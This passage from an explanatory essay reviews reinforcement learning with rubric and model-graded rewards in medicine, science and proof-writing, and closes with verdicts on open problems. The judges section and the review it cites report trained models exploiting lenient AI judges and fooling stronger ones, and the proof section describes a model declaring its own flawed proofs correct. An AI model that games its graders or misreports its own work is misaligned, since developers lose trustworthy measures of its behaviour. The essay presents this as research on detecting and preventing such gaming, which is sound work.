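GRPO then compared the 16 rewards as usual. A question with one exact answer is a special case in which the only criterion is that the answer matches.

In one example, a patient weighing 65 kg has dangerously acidic blood, and the task is to work out how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer is to start with about 150, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The rubric has two essential criteria (weighted 1.0 each), three important ones (0.7 each), one optional one (0.3) and one pitfall (0.9). These weights, which Gunjal and colleagues used in training, add up to 5.3. Suppose an answer uses the right formula (essential) and the patient's data (important) but recommends the full dose at once and meets no other criterion. This dangerous answer still earns a reward of 1.7/5.3,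 or 0.32, but GRPO will make it less likely if the other answers in the group score higher.

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with different rewards and tested it on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical test with rubrics written by physicians. They got slightly better results by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single grade from 1 to 10.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
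|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4% |
| RL, judge's grade alone | 23.9% |
| RL, judge's grade using a reference answer | 31.7% |
| RL, model's rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| RL, physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| RL, model's rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

The score was about 8 points higher when the judge had either a reference answer or a rubric written without one than when it graded unaided. It was 12 points higher when the judge had a rubric based on a reference answer. The best automatic reward therefore still depended on a person or a stronger model already knowing a good answer, which would be a serious limitation on problems that nobody has solved.

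The HealthBench scores may also overstate the method's benefit, because the test uses rubrics and the same judge, GPT-4o-mini, graded both the training and the test answers. GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, avoids most of this problem. In the main experiments, training with rubrics beat training on the judge's unaided grades by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, but by only 7% on GPQA Diamond.

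Rubrics can also supplement exact checks. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes an experiment in which a mixture of checkable questions and open-ended questions graded with rubrics worked better than either kind alone.

### Judges that accept too much

How well a rubric works depends on the model that applies it. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), a team that included several of the same researchers, tested this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained models with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models from different companies then applied the same rubrics to the same answers. These three models agreed with human experts about as well as experts usually agree with one another.

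With the weak judge, rewards rose throughout training, but the panel's scores soon levelled off. The researchers looked at criteria that the weak judge had newly marked as met since the check 25 steps earlier. In medicine, all three panel models rejected 39% of these at the start of training and 65% by the end. The weak judge often accepted an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion, or credited a claim that the answer merely implied. With the stronger judge, the share of rejected criteria stayed between 15% and 21%.

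HealthBench showed the same difference. The model trained with the weak judge reached its best score, 0.293, at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the stronger judge had reached 0.316 and was still improving when training ended. The weak judge's curve rises and then falls, like the curves Gao and colleagues measured for reward models in 2022, so dividing a judgement into criteria had not eliminated over-optimisation.

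Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to detect the peak without a panel. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compared how probable it found those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns the rubric's criteria. In all four main runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, so developers could use it to decide when to stop training.

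Even a judge that applies a rubric correctly can reward the wrong thing. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the panel of three models preferred the RL-trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics. Without the rubrics, it preferred the pre-RL model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much wordier.

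One possible reason is how the rubrics were weighted. About 90% of the weight rewarded including something, and under 9% rewarded being correct or leaving something out. It's easy to list facts that a good answer should mention, but much harder to foresee every way an answer might mislead. Gunjal and colleagues had run into the same difficulty, since removing the pitfall criteria from their model-written rubrics made no difference to the results.

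*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on flawed rewards, describes an experiment with AI judges that reason before grading. The trained model learned to fool both the judge used in training and a stronger judge meant to provide the true score, and reached a win rate of 89.6% on a creative-writing test. A high score from an AI judge is therefore weak evidence that RL has improved a model's writing. But audits may help. In another experiment in the review, an AI auditor identified all six training runs in which the model had learned to exploit its judge.

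### A model that grades proofs

Model-graded rewards have worked better for mathematical proofs, which DeepSeek had left out of R1's training. In November 2025, *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) described a model from the company that writes and grades proofs in ordinary mathematical language.

They first collected 17,503 competition problems and had a language model write proofs. Mathematicians graded a sample of the proofs, giving 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for a sound one with small errors or gaps, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The researchers then used RL to train a verifier, a model that lists the errors in a proof and predicts its grade. If the mathematicians gave a grade of s and the verifier predicted s′, the verifier's reward was 1 − |s′ − s|.

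The verifier could still earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right grade while listing errors that weren't there. To prevent this, mathematicians also graded the verifier's analyses, and the researchers trained a second model to judge whether the listed errors were real. They multiplied the verifier's reward by this model's score. The average quality of the analyses, as scored by the second model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's grades stayed as accurate as before.

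The verifier then supplied the reward for a model that wrote proofs. Since this model tended to declare its own flawed proofs correct, it also had to grade each proof it wrote. For output in the right format, the reward was

R = 0.76 × grade of the proof + 0.24 × quality of the self-assessment.

| Verifier's grade for the proof | Model's own assessment | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | 1.00 |
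| 1 | Fatally flawed | 0.76 |
| 0 | Fatally flawed, with the real errors listed | 0.24 |
| 0 | Correct | 0 |

A model that fails to prove a theorem therefore gets a higher reward if it admits the failure, and it can get a still higher one if it finds and fixes its errors before answering.

As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find. The researchers had the verifier examine each new proof many times, used further checks to confirm any errors it reported, and trained the verifier on the resulting grades. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human grading entirely.

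The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs, so a lenient verifier cannot explain the results. But the scores reflect a great deal of search as well as RL, because the model started with 64 candidate proofs per problem, checked each one 64 times, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds.

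A project at Nvidia gives a better idea of what RL contributed. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained Nemotron 3 Ultra, a model with 550 billion parameters, using largely the same reward but without the part for self-assessment. They tested the model before and after RL with the same search procedure on 30 hard problems, worth 7 points each. Its score, as graded by three models from other companies, rose from 162 to 180 out of 210, a gain equivalent to two or three problems. *QED-Nano* (2026) reports that RL with a rubric-based grader also raised a tiny model's scores on two tests of proof writing.

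Nvidia's full system, which combined three versions of the model, officially took part in the 2026 IMO and scored 30 out of 42, one point above the gold-medal threshold. Both the system's own verifier and the outside models had estimated a score of about 32, because they overrated two proofs that the official graders gave only one point each.

Moshkov and colleagues found a similar blind spot in their own tests. They accepted a proof only if all 16 judgements from two versions of the model gave it full marks. In an audit of 300 difficult proofs, this rule accepted only 1.1% of the incorrect ones but rejected 81% of the correct ones. A counterexample disproved the conclusion of one accepted proof, and eight further judgements from a third version of the model had also missed the error.

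Proofs probably suit this method because a grader can show exactly where a proof fails, and other graders can confirm it. But an essay can be dull without having an identifiable mistake, so the success of proof graders does not mean that similar rewards will soon work for essays or jokes.

### Open problems and the "AlphaGo Moment"

In a 2025 talk, Yue and colleagues asked whether language models had reached their own "AlphaGo Moment", and concluded that RLVR in the open-source community might not have reached it yet. In a 2016 game, AlphaGo's 37th move became famous because the program had found the strategy for itself. A language model has far more possible outputs to explore than a Go program has moves. Pretraining makes this manageable by guiding the model towards plausible answers, but it may also keep the model close to familiar ones. Yue and colleagues suggested larger and more varied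 environments, better exploration, feedback on intermediate steps, and the use of tools.

According to The Decoder's summary, David Silver and Richard Sutton argue in their essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that the next wave of advanced AI needs to learn directly from experience and independent action, rather than just copy human language or judgements.

Less than a year after Yue's talk, AI systems solved problems that human experts had failed to solve for decades. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). The result implies that, for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is NP-hard, so almost all experts expect that no efficient method exists. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on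 the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

On November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Aaronson explains the result in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). The permanent of a matrix is defined like the determinant but without the minus signs. A computer can calculate a determinant efficiently, but the proofs show that no method using only a polynomial number of additions and multiplications can calculate the permanent. The question had been open since the late 1970s.

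These proofs show that AI can beat people at some open-ended problems. If Moshkovitz is right about the new construction, they also include the kind of discovery that made AlphaGo's move famous. The proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every logical step, so it would be hard to argue that they were accepted only because an AI judge was lenient.

Nobody can tell from a finished proof whether the model succeeded mainly because of pretraining, SFT, RL or extensive search during the attempt. To measure RL's contribution, a laboratory would have to compare the same model before and after RL on problems of this difficulty, with the same amount of search.

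The proofs also only partly support Karpathy's reasoning. Finding a proof is open-ended, because nobody knows in advance which ideas will work, but checking a formal proof is not. AI has therefore surpassed people on problems with an exact check, but that doesn't show what would happen if developers found an equally dependable reward for writing.

Silver and Sutton's case has similar gaps. In its final rounds, DeepSeekMath-V2 learned from proofs and grades that AI had produced, without new human grades. But it started from a model pretrained on human text, and its verifier was first trained on mathematicians' grades. It is an example of AI moving beyond human judgements after extensive training on them, so it doesn't show that AI can do without them.

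### Verdicts

The claim that large gains require an interactive environment was wrong for mathematics, where RL on self-contained questions was enough. Whether training in interactive environments expands the range of problems agents can solve is unsettled. The study that varied both attempts and searches found that training let agents solve only a few more problems.

The claim that open-ended tasks lack a usable reward was partly right. Model-graded rewards now work well enough to improve strong models at writing proofs. In medicine and science, training with rubrics improved answers, but further training could make them worse while the reward kept rising. Creative writing still has no dependable reward.

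The prediction that models would beat people at open-ended problems came true in mathematics in 2026. The claim that better rewards would be the reason is unsettled, because one cannot tell from the proofs alone how much RL contributed.
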